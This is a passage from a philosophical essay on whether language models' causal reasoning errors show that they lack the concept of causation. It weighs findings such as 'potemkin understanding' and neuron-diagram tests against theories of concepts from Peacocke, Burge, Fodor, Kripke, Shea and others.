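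The parity argument doesn't need a shared mechanism, because its conclusion is only that the error doesn't prove the concept absent. But we often excuse a human error by pointing to a human limitation, and that excuse doesn't apply to a network without the limitation. Bowers gives an example in a comment on Mayo's post. Centaur, a model published in *Nature*, predicted people's behaviour better than earlier cognitive models in 159 of 160 psychology experiments. People can remember about seven digits in a standard memory test, but when Bowers and colleagues changed the test materials, Centaur often recalled 256. A limited memory for numbers therefore couldn't excuse Centaur's mistakes on a causal problem.

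The parity argument also doesn't imply that an error is disqualifying if people never make it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that any failure by a language model shows that it lacks the ability in question. For example, networks can mistake a picture of a cat for a dog after changes too small for people to see. Firestone describes a study in which researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several such networks. To fool these networks, the researchers had to make changes that looked doglike to people too, at least in a brief glimpse. Part of the original difference between networks and people therefore came from how well each could see, rather than from their concepts of a cat.

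If a language model's causal answer changes when meaningless strings replace the variable names, the explanation might be equally superficial. The model receives an unfamiliar string as several tokens, which may make it hard to keep track of which variable is which. If so, the errors should largely disappear when the variables have short, distinct labels instead, and any that persist need another explanation.

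### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues propose the most precise standard based on human errors. They argue that an exam with a few dozen questions can show that a student understands a concept because, of the countless possible ways to misunderstand it, people fall into only a few predictable ones. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A good exam therefore needs only enough questions to catch the usual misunderstandings.

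In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. Call the correct interpretation *c*, and let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of items with this property:

For every *f* in *H*, if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

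A person who gets every item in the keystone set right must have the correct interpretation. A system has potemkin understanding if it gets every item right without having the correct interpretation. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

Suppose people misunderstood "cause" in only two ways, taking it to mean either "regularly comes before" or "goes together with". Anyone with either misunderstanding would accept "The cock's crow causes the sunrise", so rejecting it would be enough to show that a person understood the word. But a language model could pass this test without understanding the concept. It might reject the sentence because so many writers use it as an example of a false cause, and still accept "The swallows' departure causes the winter".

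Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, none of them causal. They used a correct definition as the initial test of understanding, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, write their own under various constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme where the scheme required one, and then recognised that the words did not rhyme.

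Mancoridis and colleagues also had models judge their own work in two tests. In one, a model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to say in a separate conversation which it was. In the other, a model that had answered an exam question correctly made up related questions, answered them and marked its own answers. They doubled the error rate where guessing would be right half the time, so that 1 means no better than chance. The table shows the raw shares, with this doubling undone.

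| Test | Reported rate | Raw share |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples after a correct definition | 0.55 | about 28% wrong |
| Writing examples after a correct definition | 0.40 | 40% wrong |
| Editing examples after a correct definition | 0.40 | 40% wrong |
| Judging its own examples | 0.22 | about 11% inconsistent |
| Marking its own answers | 0.62 | about 31% inconsistent |

Even without the doubling, these are high error rates for concepts that the models could define. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and newer ones may do better. Mancoridis and colleagues also considered the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test. When they simulated a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, passing it made success on further questions only modestly more likely.

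"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that the models' concepts are incoherent, which fits some models better than others. When models judged their own examples, GPT-4o's error rate was 0.64 but DeepSeek-R1's was only 0.04, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. DeepSeek-R1 still had a rate of 0.47 when classifying examples, so self-contradiction can't fully explain its mistakes there.

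It is less clear that people who can define these concepts would do much better. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of failures that they thought no person who understood the concept would produce, but they didn't report error rates for people on the same tasks, so Buckner's warning applies here. One task was to construct a game with nine possible outcomes, of which an exact number had to be Pareto optimal (no player could do better without another doing worse). Sometimes the game also couldn't use any number twice. An economics student could define Pareto optimality and still make a mistake. For some questions about psychological biases, the right answer was the one that a majority of three psychologists gave. A psychologist outvoted by the other two would have failed the question, but that would hardly show that she didn't understand the bias.

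The formal definition of potemkin understanding also doesn't separate careless mistakes from misunderstandings. An interpretation is correct only if it gets every item right, so one wrong answer after a correct definition is enough for potemkin understanding. If we leave people's careless mistakes out of *H* and count only their misunderstandings, we need to know that a model's wrong answer reflects a misunderstanding before we can hold it against the model. If we include careless mistakes, people can also define a concept perfectly and then get an example wrong, so a definition is not a keystone even for them.

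The ability to define causation would be a poor central requirement for having the concept. A scientist can explain that correlation does not imply causation and still draw a causal conclusion from a correlation in her own data. A language model that did the same would be making a common human mistake.

The framework is more convincing as a warning about high scores. If networks can go wrong in ways that people don't, a test designed to catch human misunderstandings may miss theirs, so a high score is weaker evidence of understanding in a network than in a student. But a network whose mistakes are unlike ours may still have the concept. Several of the literary concepts, such as slant rhyme and the anapest (a metrical foot), depend on how words sound, which a model trained on text has to infer from spelling and from what people write about pronunciation. It might understand what a slant rhyme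 is and still be bad at recognizing one.

Imagine an alien that can plan experiments, repair engines and say what would have happened if a bridge had been stronger, but gets every causal question wrong if it contains the number seven. No human makes that mistake. By Mancoridis and colleagues' definition, the alien has only potemkin understanding of causation if it passes a keystone set with no sevens in it. Yet it plainly thinks about what causes what, and its problem seems to be with the number seven.

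## What having a concept requires, and which errors each standard allows

The alien seems to have the concept of causation because it can do many other things that call for it, such as planning experiments and repairing engines. Philosophers disagree about which of these abilities, if any, a thinker must have. Some hold that anyone who doesn't make certain inferences lacks the concept. Others think that someone can be wrong about nearly everything to do with a thing and still think about it. Few of them had neural networks in mind, and most of their examples concern logic, trees or diseases, so we have to work out what their standards imply about causal mistakes.

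### Essential inferences

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke argues that a concept is defined by its possession condition, which states what a thinker must be able or disposed to do to have it. One of his examples is conjunction, the concept that "and" expresses. To have it, a thinker must find certain inferences "primitively compelling" because of their form. Someone who believes that it is cold and believes that it is raining should find it obvious, without working it out from anything else, that it is cold and raining; if she doesn't, she means something else by "and".

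There is no agreed possession condition for causation. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) develops the interventionist definition of causation to explain what causal claims mean, not what it takes to understand them, but the definition suggests three requirements that a possession condition might include. A thinker should treat causes as ways to change their effects, so that she expects a thermometer's reading to rise if someone heats the room. She should treat causation as having a direction, so that she doesn't expect the room to warm up if someone holds a match to the thermometer. And she should distinguish seeing from doing, as the first two levels of Pearl's ladder do.

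These requirements can separate two systems that make the same mistake. The citizen of the imaginary Murcia and a system that has learned only associations both say that rain would have a probability of 0.52 if someone made the church pray. They can differ on what would happen to the prayers if someone made it rain by seeding the clouds. Prayer occurs with rain with probability 0.176 and without rain with probability 0.164, and rain has a probability of 0.32. The probability of prayer is therefore 0.176 / 0.32, or 0.55, when it rains, and 0.164 / 0.68, or 0.24, when it doesn't. A system that treats every association as an effect will answer that seeding the clouds would raise the chance of prayer from 0.24 to 0.55. The citizen is wrong that prayer brings rain, but he won't give that answer, because he treats causation as having a direction and doesn't think that rain brings prayer.

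A thinker can meet this standard despite drawing one false causal belief from a correlation, but not if it never distinguishes seeing from doing. Giving too little weight to an alternative cause violates none of the three requirements. We could add a fourth, that learning of one cause should make a thinker suspect the other less, but people typically meet that too, because they do lower their suspicion, even if not by enough. Changing an answer when only the variable names change is a more serious error. Peacocke requires a thinker to accept an inference because of its form, and someone who accepts it for smoking and cancer but not for X1 and X2 seems to be responding to something else.

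The three requirements risk circularity because they describe the thinker in causal terms. Woodward admits that his definition is circular in a sense, because an intervention is itself a cause. He considers this harmless, since we can recognise an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. But a thinker who had to think about interventions before she could have the concept of causation could never acquire it. We can avoid this by requiring only behaviour, such as reaching for the switch when she wants light, but then a rat that presses a lever for food may qualify too. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) charges Peacocke's account with circularity and questions his distinction between inferences that constitute a concept and inferences that depend on beliefs about the facts.

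In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Donald Davidson argued that a belief can be about something only if the believer has many true beliefs about it, since otherwise nothing would make it a belief about that thing and not another. He did not single out any inference as essential. We say that some ancient people believed the earth was flat, but Davidson suggested that if they shared none of our other beliefs about the earth, we should be less sure they were thinking of it. The citizen of Murcia easily meets this standard because, although he is wrong about prayer, he knows that rain makes crops grow and that a shut gate keeps the goats in.

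Language models also produce many true sentences about causes, but for Davidson these would count only if they expressed beliefs. He thought that a creature could have beliefs only if it had the concept of belief, and so had some idea that it could be wrong. Without that requirement, models would do well by his standard. He also didn't say how many false beliefs are too many, so his standard rules out a system that gets almost everything about causes wrong but leaves many less extreme cases undecided.

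### Experts who reject an essential inference

Timothy Williamson's examples challenge any list of inferences that a person must accept to have a concept. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he discusses Vann McGee, a logician who rejects modus ponens, the rule that "If p, then q" and "p" together give "q". One of McGee's counterexamples concerns the 1980 US presidential election. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, led the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and John Anderson, another Republican, was far behind. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But Carter was the likely winner in that case. Many logicians think McGee is wrong about the rule, but it would be absurd to say he doesn't know what "if" means.

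The philosophy of causation has similar cases. Phil Dowe defines causation through conserved quantities such as energy. When a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, no energy passes from the omission to the plant, so Dowe denies that the omission strictly caused the death. He can agree that watering the plant would have saved it. He therefore rejects the inference from "changing X would change Y" to "X causes Y", which interventionists consider central, yet he obviously has the concept of causation.

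A defender of Peacocke could reply that Dowe would still water his plants, so he has kept the disposition and only disagrees about the theory. Williamson answers this kind of reply by saying that an expert could lose the disposition too and still understand the word, because the rest of her usage would connect her with other speakers. This is plausible if the rest of her usage is extensive enough. McGee objects to modus ponens only for an unusual class of sentences, and Dowe departs from common usage mostly about omissions and preventions. Neither example shows that someone could still be thinking about causes if they stopped treating them as means of changing their effects, ignored the direction of causation and confused seeing with doing, all at once.

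In *Unpacking a dog*, a review of Peacocke's book, Fodor doubts that any informative inference is essential to a concept. If dogs turned out to be robots from Mars, someone could have the concept of a dog and rightly reject even the seemingly safe inference that dogs are animals. Peacocke had proposed that two concepts differ if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Fodor's counterexample is Jones, who blew himself up because he didn't know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same. Learning this would have been informative for Jones, although the two words express one concept.

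If Fodor is right, no single wrong inference can show that a thinker lacks the concept of causation. A pattern of wrong inferences could still be evidence that she is thinking about something else, as when the system in Murcia treats every association as running both ways. We would have to weigh that evidence case by case, without a rule for which inferences matter.

### Borrowing a meaning from others

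Tyler Burge's "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) describes a man who is wrong about the definition of a word he uses. The man has had arthritis for years and knows many ordinary things about it, including that it makes his joints stiff. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

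Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. There his belief would be true, but it would be about a different condition. What he thinks about therefore depends partly on how the people around him use the word. Philosophers call it deference when someone uses a word with the meaning that others in the community give it, despite an incomplete grasp of that meaning. In the original case, the patient defers to his doctor, so his false belief is about arthritis rather than a condition of his own invention.

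A thinker who deferred about the word "cause" in this way could make any of our three mistakes and still have the concept. But deference shows in how she responds to correction. Burge's patient, once corrected, would not go on to report arthritis in his other thigh. If a network took back its claim that prayer brings rain and then made the same mistake about chocolate and Nobel prizes, it would not have learned much from the correction. If it accepted wrong corrections as readily as right ones, we should call that compliance rather than deference.

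Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that having received only text doesn't prevent a language model from deferring to others about the world. In their example, Luke has read just one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete, though it was Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief can't be what makes the name refer to Peano. The name refers to Peano because speakers have passed it down to Luke from people who knew him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the pattern would refer to nobody, because it would have no such history.

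Text in a training set has this kind of history, even if the model has no access to it. So Mandelkern and Linzen reject the argument that a system whose inputs are only strings of symbols can't produce words that refer. They think the answer depends on whether a language model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They leave that question open, but find the usual reasons for saying no unconvincing. Perhaps a member has to draw some of the inferences that other members draw, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". A language model should learn connections between words better than anything else, so this requirement would not exclude it.

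Intentions are a more serious obstacle. Mandelkern and Linzen use Saul Kripke's theory of names, and Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that one can accept the theory and still require such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen think that only an implicit intention could be necessary, since children use names successfully without any thoughts about their linguistic community. They don't say whether models can have an implicit intention. Millière and Buckner describe two attempts to do without the intention. Koch proposes that a model's design can replace it, because the design makes the model continue past patterns of use. Pepp holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name's reference.

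Even if one of these proposals works, it would not show that a model has a concept of causation. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. The word "causes" in a printed encyclopedia refers to causation because of where the text came from, but the encyclopedia has no concepts. According to Millière and Buckner, Borg accepts a similar gap, holding that a model's outputs get their content by deference to the linguistic community, while the model still lacks what conscious understanding requires.

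Deferring to others also helps a thinker less with "cause" than with "arthritis". Burge's patient was missing one fact about a disease, but he already knew what diseases, joints and pain are. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still knows that both are trees. Someone who relied on others for the entire meaning of "cause" would have no comparable knowledge. She could repeat the true sentence "smoking causes cancer", but she would have no reason to expect less cancer if people stopped smoking.

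A thought experiment by Mandelkern and Linzen shows the same thing, though they didn't intend it to. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen that displays text and sends his replies. Most people would agree with them that Izzy's words refer to things outside. But one of his messages is "Get me out of here!", which he has no reason to send unless he thinks the reader could free him. If we believe that Izzy understands causes, we believe it because of messages like this, not because of the history of his words.

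### Tracking causation

Fodor says that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs. His account relies on neither essential inferences nor the community. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, sets out the theory of content behind it, on which only lawful relations between the mind and the world determine what a concept is about. A person could then reason terribly about dogs and still have the concept, provided that something in her mind responds to dogs in the right way. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, objects that being able to think about something is still an ability, so Fodor hasn't escaped the kind of theory he attacks. A greater problem for our purposes is that whether a network can think about causation is the question we wanted the account to help us answer.

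The idea of lawful relations is more helpful, because we can look for such relations in a network. Suppose that some internal state of a network occurs whenever two things, X and Y, are strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. By Fodor's standard, the state is about correlation, even if the network reliably prints the word "cause" when the state occurs. To be about causation, the state would have to depend on whether the relation is causal, for instance by disappearing when an experimenter assigns X at random and Y stops varying with it. So by this standard, a network can have the concept of causation and still reason badly about causes, including by explaining away too weakly, but it can't generally fail to tell causation from correlation. The standard also has to allow for misrepresentation, because a state that tracks causation will sometimes occur where there is none.

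### A mistake or a different meaning?

Suppose a network answers causal questions correctly when the variables have familiar names, but only reports the correlation when they are named X1 and X2. We would naturally say that it applies the concept of causation badly. But we could also define "quausation" as causation between things with familiar names and correlation between all other things, and the network's answers would then all be correct judgments about quausation.

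This adapts a puzzle from Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines that he has never added numbers as large as 57, and that someone now asks him for 68 + 57. He answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so he should have answered 5. All his earlier answers fit both functions, so they can't show which one he meant.

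Kripke argues that having been disposed all along to say 125 doesn't show that someone meant addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, her dispositions fit some other function perfectly, and we can call her answers mistakes only if we already know that she meant addition. The distinction between competence and performance has the same problem. A researcher who says that a network has the concept of causation, and that unfamiliar names merely interfere with its performance, has already assumed that its answers are about causation and not quausation. Kripke notes that we can ask what a calculator's designer intended, but we can't do the same for a trained network, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

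The sceptic's argument applies equally to people, so it gives us no special reason to deny that a network has the concept. Kripke's own solution, drawn from Wittgenstein, is that we say someone means addition when her answers agree with ours often enough for us to treat her as a member of the community. We also watch what she does when her answers conflict. Suppose a student solved a problem about smoking and cancer correctly but got the same problem wrong with X1 and X2, and we showed her both answers. If she meant causation, she should recognise that one of them must be wrong, whereas if she meant quausation, she would see nothing to correct. Such checks can't refute the sceptic, however many we run, but they tell us much more than extra test scores would.

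### Using the same concept everywhere

Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), bears directly on changes of name. It requires that someone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for every property G that she has an idea of. If we extend the constraint to relations, someone who can think that smoking causes cancer, and who has ideas of prayer and rain, must also be able to think that prayer causes rain and that rain causes prayer. By this standard, a system that could connect only smoking with cancer, and only in that order, would lack a concept of causation.

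The constraint concerns which thoughts a thinker can have, not whether those thoughts are correct. The citizen of Murcia satisfies it just by thinking that prayer causes rain. Similarly, a network that answers wrongly about X1 and X2 may have represented the causal claim and then miscalculated. To tell whether it was unable to represent the claim, we need some idea of how it gets from a question to an answer.

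Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes two kinds of inferential step. A content-specific step is reliable only because of the particular contents involved. Someone who has met many dogs may go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", but this habit doesn't help her draw conclusions about parrots. A step that is not content-specific works the same way whatever the contents are. We infer that Abe flies from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow", and we can use the same procedure to infer that a particular meerkat is skittish from "All meerkats are skittish".

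Both kinds of step can produce causal answers. A network could learn to go straight from "ban smoking" to "less cancer", or it could use a general procedure, such as deleting arrows from a causal graph as in the Murcia example. The general procedure would work just as well for X1 and X2, or for things nobody has named yet.

According to Shea, a basic deep network learns mainly content-specific steps. Which images it should label "train" has no bearing on which it should label "cherry", so training builds a large collection of separate dispositions. His claim is about the patterns of activity that represent things. At a lower level, the network multiplies and adds numbers in the same way whatever they represent. He thinks that humans can use concepts both in general reasoning and in content-specific shortcuts, such as the direct step from "whale" to "mammal".

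This helps us judge Yu and Zhou's results with placeholder names. A thinker who uses both general procedures and shortcuts should do somewhat worse when the names no longer trigger the shortcuts, so a moderate drop is tolerable. A fall to the level of guessing suggests that the thinker had no general procedure. On questions about interventions, the five small models lost 7.6 points of their 11.8-point lead over guessing, or nearly two thirds. That seems to count against them, but they also had to answer without writing out their steps. Shea finds that general procedures are particularly useful in a system that can store information explicitly and retrieve it, and writing out the steps may give a language model a similar ability.

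He also accepts that networks can learn general procedures, and mentions signs of this in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. There is now more evidence. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned variable binding, the ability to keep track of which value belongs to which variable, whatever the values are. Researchers have also found that some language models attach a shared marker to an entity and its attributes, which lets the model track which attributes belong to which entity. These results don't concern causation, but they mean we can't assume that a current language model has only the abilities of a basic deep network.

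### Degrees and proxies

Researchers have long argued about whether apes and crows understand causes. Starzak and Gray (2021), in "Towards ending the animal cognition war", propose replacing the yes-or-no question with a comparison of species along three dimensions: the range of sources from which an animal gets causal information, how well it integrates that information, and how explicitly it represents it. For example, a rat may learn that pressing a lever brings food without realising that the lever would work equally well if another rat pressed it or something fell on it. An animal understands more if it learns from its own actions, the actions of others and events in which nobody acts, and combines what it learns.

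On this approach, a causal mistake lowers our estimate on one dimension but doesn't settle whether the network has the concept. A network that knows many causal facts from text but can't combine two of them would rank low on integration. One that can reason about smoking but not about X1 would probably rank low on explicitness. Such a profile is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, and it fits the way children develop. But we still have to decide which profiles count as having the concept, because even a thermostat has a profile, with very low values on every dimension.

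In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) takes another intermediate position, that deep networks have stand-ins for concepts. He calls something in a network a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in all of those tasks but not in at least one task outside the set. His main evidence comes from experiments by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures. When they switched off the units associated with trees, trees disappeared from the pictures, so these units did part of what a concept of a tree does for someone drawing a landscape.

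Boge thinks the network would need meaningful connections between the concept of causation and other concepts to have the concept itself. He cites the parrot Alex, who could say whether new objects had the same colour or the same shape. Boge adopts an account of Alex's abilities on which having a concept of one colour requires having a concept of a contrasting colour, as well as at least two contrasting concepts of another kind, such as two shapes, that can be combined with the colours. For causation, a comparable minimum might be the ability to contrast causing something with preventing it, and to apply both concepts to a variety of events.

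Boge infers from the picture network's mistakes that it had no such connections. Some of its pictures of bedrooms contained meaningless greyish-violet smudges, and he argues that if the network treated smudges as just as much a part of a bedroom as beds, it is doubtful that anything in the picture meant something to it. But Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused such flaws. If they could remove the smudges and leave the beds, the smudges weren't an essential part of how the network represented beds. A painter with a leaking brush can also leave meaningless smudges on a picture of a bedroom, even though she knows what a bedroom is.

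The idea of a proxy doesn't depend on that example. Something in a language model that produces sensible answers about smoking and cancer, but fails when those names are removed, fits the definition well. However, Boge defines a proxy by comparison with the concepts that explain how people and animals behave, and he accepts that these concepts sometimes explain failures too. So if a network fails a task that people also fail, such as giving an alternative cause its full weight, that failure can't show that the network has only a proxy.

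### Who decides that an answer is wrong?

All these standards assume that we can recognise a causal mistake, but even experts disagree about what caused particular events. In an example by Christopher Hitchcock, a woman poisons a man's coffee and he dies. If she hadn't poisoned it, an accomplice would have. Almost everyone says that she caused his death. But under the simple rule that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, she didn't, because he would have died anyway.

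Philosophers draw such cases as neuron diagrams, in which circles fire or stay silent and the connections between them stimulate or block firing. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, described 25 of these diagrams in words and asked chatbots what caused the last event. GPT-3.5 gave the right causes for one diagram, while GPT-4 was right on 13 and partly right on two more. In February 2025, they gave three newer models a shorter test that asked only for the earliest causes. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was fully right on 14 diagrams and partly right on 9, DeepSeek-R1 was fully right on 10 and partly right on 15, and o3-mini was fully right on 2. In a small additional check, replacing letters such as A and B with "Aness" and "Bness" did not change the results.

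Vervoort and Nikolaev based their answer key on the intuitive answers in a standard book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, and used their own judgment for diagrams the book doesn't cover. They also devised a definition of causation that gives the same answers as the key. But they found it by trying out definitions on these same diagrams, so the agreement is not independent support for the definition or the key.

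The answer key is most open to dispute when one event both creates a threat and averts it. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused her to duck, and ducking caused her survival. By the answer key, an event like the boulder is not a cause of the survival, so causes of causes aren't always causes. David Lewis, who made neuron diagrams popular, argued that they are. His answers in such cases would be marked wrong, although he clearly had the concept of causation.

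GPT-4 made a different kind of mistake on a diagram of this type. It correctly worked out that the event that would have prevented the outcome did not happen, but concluded from this that the outcome did not happen either. No theory of causation supports that inference. In a case with the same structure as the poisoned coffee, GPT-4 named the right causes but said that the back-up cause had blocked its own effect, when the description stated that the successful cause had blocked that effect. Vervoort and Nikolaev marked the answer as correct despite this error.

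An answer that a competent philosopher could defend can't be a disqualifying error, so a fair test has to use questions on which the rival theories agree. Many questions qualify. Given the causal graph for Murcia, no serious theory implies that making the church pray would bring rain. We can calculate the size of the drop in explaining away using only probability theory and the stated assumption that the two causes are independent. Vervoort and Nikolaev didn't test people on their diagrams, but they suspect that people would struggle to match the better models. If they are right, many of the models' wrong answers on those diagrams would also be tolerable by the parity argument.

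The following table applies the standards to the three test cases.

| Standard | Too little explaining away | Taking a correlation for a causal effect | Changing the answer with the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacocke's possession conditions, with requirements from Woodward | Tolerable | Disqualifying only if the thinker never distinguishes seeing from doing | Disqualifying if the thinker accepts the inferences only for certain contents |
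| Davidson's background of true beliefs | Tolerable | Tolerable unless most of the thinker's causal beliefs are false | Tolerable on the same condition |
| Williamson's competent dissenters | Tolerable | Tolerable if the rest of the thinker's usage is normal | Tolerable on the same condition |
| Burge's deference | Tolerable | Tolerable if the thinker accepts correction | Tolerable if the thinker accepts correction |
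| Fodor's tracking | Tolerable | Disqualifying if the internal state tracks correlation in general | Tolerable unless the state tracks the names instead of causation |
| Kripke's rule-following problem | Answers alone can't decide | Answers alone can't decide | Answers alone can't decide |
| Evans's generality constraint | Tolerable | Tolerable | Disqualifying only if the thinker can't form the thought at all |
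| Shea's two kinds of computation | Tolerable | Tolerable in a single case | A moderate drop is tolerable; a fall to guessing suggests that there is no general procedure |
| Starzak and Gray's degrees | Slightly lower degree | Lower degree if general | Lower degree |
| Boge's concept proxies | Tolerable, since people do it too | A sign of a mere proxy if general | A sign of a mere proxy if people would not do the same |

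## The view that a theory of representation must decide

The citizen of the imaginary Murcia and a system that has learned only associations both answer 0.52 when asked how likely rain would be if someone made the church pray. The answer can't show which of them is thinking about causes, so some philosophers would examine their internal states. The citizen has an internal state that represents prayer as causing rain, and he is wrong because that state is false. The system may have no internal state that represents one thing as causing another.

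On this view, an error is tolerable if the thinker misrepresents causal structure, meaning that it has a state with a definite causal content and that content is false. An error is disqualifying if the thinker makes it because nothing inside it represents causal structure. This distinction would explain how the same wrong answer can be tolerable in one case and disqualifying in another, and it doesn't depend on which mistakes people happen to make.

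The view relies on a distinction between a representation's vehicle, which does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. On a road map, a red line is a vehicle and a motorway is its content. In a network, the vehicle would be an internal pattern of activity. A red line is neither true nor false in itself, and the map is wrong only if the line stands for a motorway that isn't there. Likewise, we need to know what a network's state stands for before we can say that it misrepresents causes.

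A thinker can also get a wrong answer from a correct representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a traveller who uses an accurate map of Toronto with a reversed compass. She reliably gets lost, but she still has a map of Toronto. Similarly, a network could correctly represent drought as the cause of both prayer and rain but then get the arithmetic wrong, and that error would be tolerable too.

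### Flies, bees and correlations

When a fly passes a frog, it produces a state in the frog's brain that makes the frog snap. The state seems to represent a fly. But a bee sometimes produces the same state, and the frog snaps at the bee too. Millière and Buckner use this case against the simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it. By that theory, the frog's state means "fly or bee", so the frog was right about the bee. We could excuse any other mistake in the same way, by adding its cause to what the state means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

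Suppose a network enters a certain state when it processes two variables, one of which causes the other, and sometimes also when the two merely share a cause. If the state means "causes", the network misrepresents prayer and rain, but if it means "causes or merely correlates with", the network represents them correctly.

The problem is harder for causation than for the frog. We might reject "fly or bee" because it looks like an arbitrary list. But variables are usually correlated because one causes the other or because something else causes both, so "causes or merely correlates with" means little more than "correlates with". Correlation is a natural thing to keep track of, so we need a better reason to prefer the causal reading.

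### What training selected the state for

According to many theories, that reason lies in the state's function. A heart's function is to pump blood because that is why hearts evolved, and a diseased heart still has that function. Likewise, a state whose function is to indicate flies can occur in error.

Fred Dretske applied this idea to learning. Buckner (2021) sets out Dretske's account and its main difficulty in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*. An animal's brain has states that happen to indicate features of its surroundings. If acting on one of these states brings rewards, learning gives that state control over the action. Dretske held that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the feature that made it useful.

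In Dretske's early work, a state N indicated a feature F only if P(F | N) = 1, so a state could misrepresent only outside the environment where the animal had learned. This is unrealistic, because animals make mistakes while they learn. He later relaxed the requirement, but then a state can indicate too many things. A state that makes a bird peck may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks, and we can't determine from the rewards alone which of these it represents.

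The same dilemma arises for causation. Suppose that during training a state occurs for 1,000 pairs of correlated variables, and in 900 of those pairs one variable causes the other. Then P(causation | state) is 0.9 and P(correlation | state) is 1. On Dretske's strict version, the state means correlation, so it is not in error when it occurs for prayer and rain.

On the relaxed version, the answer depends on why training kept the state. If training rewarded the network for predicting one variable from the other, the state was useful in all 1,000 cases, and causation doesn't explain why training kept it. If training rewarded correct answers about interventions, the state helped in 900 cases and did harm in the other 100, so training kept it because it usually indicated causation. The mistake about Murcia is a misrepresentation of causal structure only in this second case.

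On this view, two networks could have the same weights but different training histories, and give the same wrong answer, yet only one of them would be misrepresenting causation. Anyone who thinks that having a concept depends only on what a thinker can do now will find this hard to accept.

Theories based on selection also disagree about what a toad's state represents when it sees prey. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe Karen Neander's view that the state represents small, dark, moving objects, although it evolved because it helped toads catch flies. On this view, a toad that snaps at a pellet correctly represents what is in front of it. If we treated networks in the same way, a network's state might represent typical signs of causation, such as one event regularly following another, rather than causation itself. In many apparent causal errors, the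 network would then be correctly representing those signs.

### Structure that a system exploits

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that several kinds of relation between internal states and the world can ground content, including correlation and structural correspondence. In a structural correspondence, relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus respond to particular places, and the links between the cells mirror which places are close together. Such a relation can ground content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the relation helps to explain how the system succeeds at what evolution or learning has shaped it to do. Shea holds that a system can represent causal structure by structural correspondence.

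Suppose a network has one state for prayer and another for rain, with a link that points from prayer to rain. If the network only ever predicts one from observing the other, a link from rain to prayer could encode the same probabilities and would lead to the same predictions. The link's direction can't explain the network's success, so the link represents dependence rather than causation.

A network that also has to predict the results of interventions will do badly if its links point the wrong way. When it does well, that is partly because its links match the real causes. The match needn't be perfect, so a network that usually gets the links right can still have a false link from prayer to rain, which would misrepresent causal structure.

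A network that explains away too little may not be misrepresenting anything. It might correctly represent a flat battery and an empty tank as independent causes but adjust its probabilities too little, much as the traveller in Toronto misuses her map. But if it represents a link between the battery and the tank that the problem rules out, it misrepresents the structure.

Failing when the variables are called X1 and X2 may be another kind of error. If the network forms no links for those names, it has not represented anything falsely, just as a frog that overlooks a fly at dusk hasn't mistaken it for something else. A system that occasionally overlooks a causal relation may still have the concept of causation. If it can represent such relations only for a few familiar names, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the concept.

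### What learning would correct

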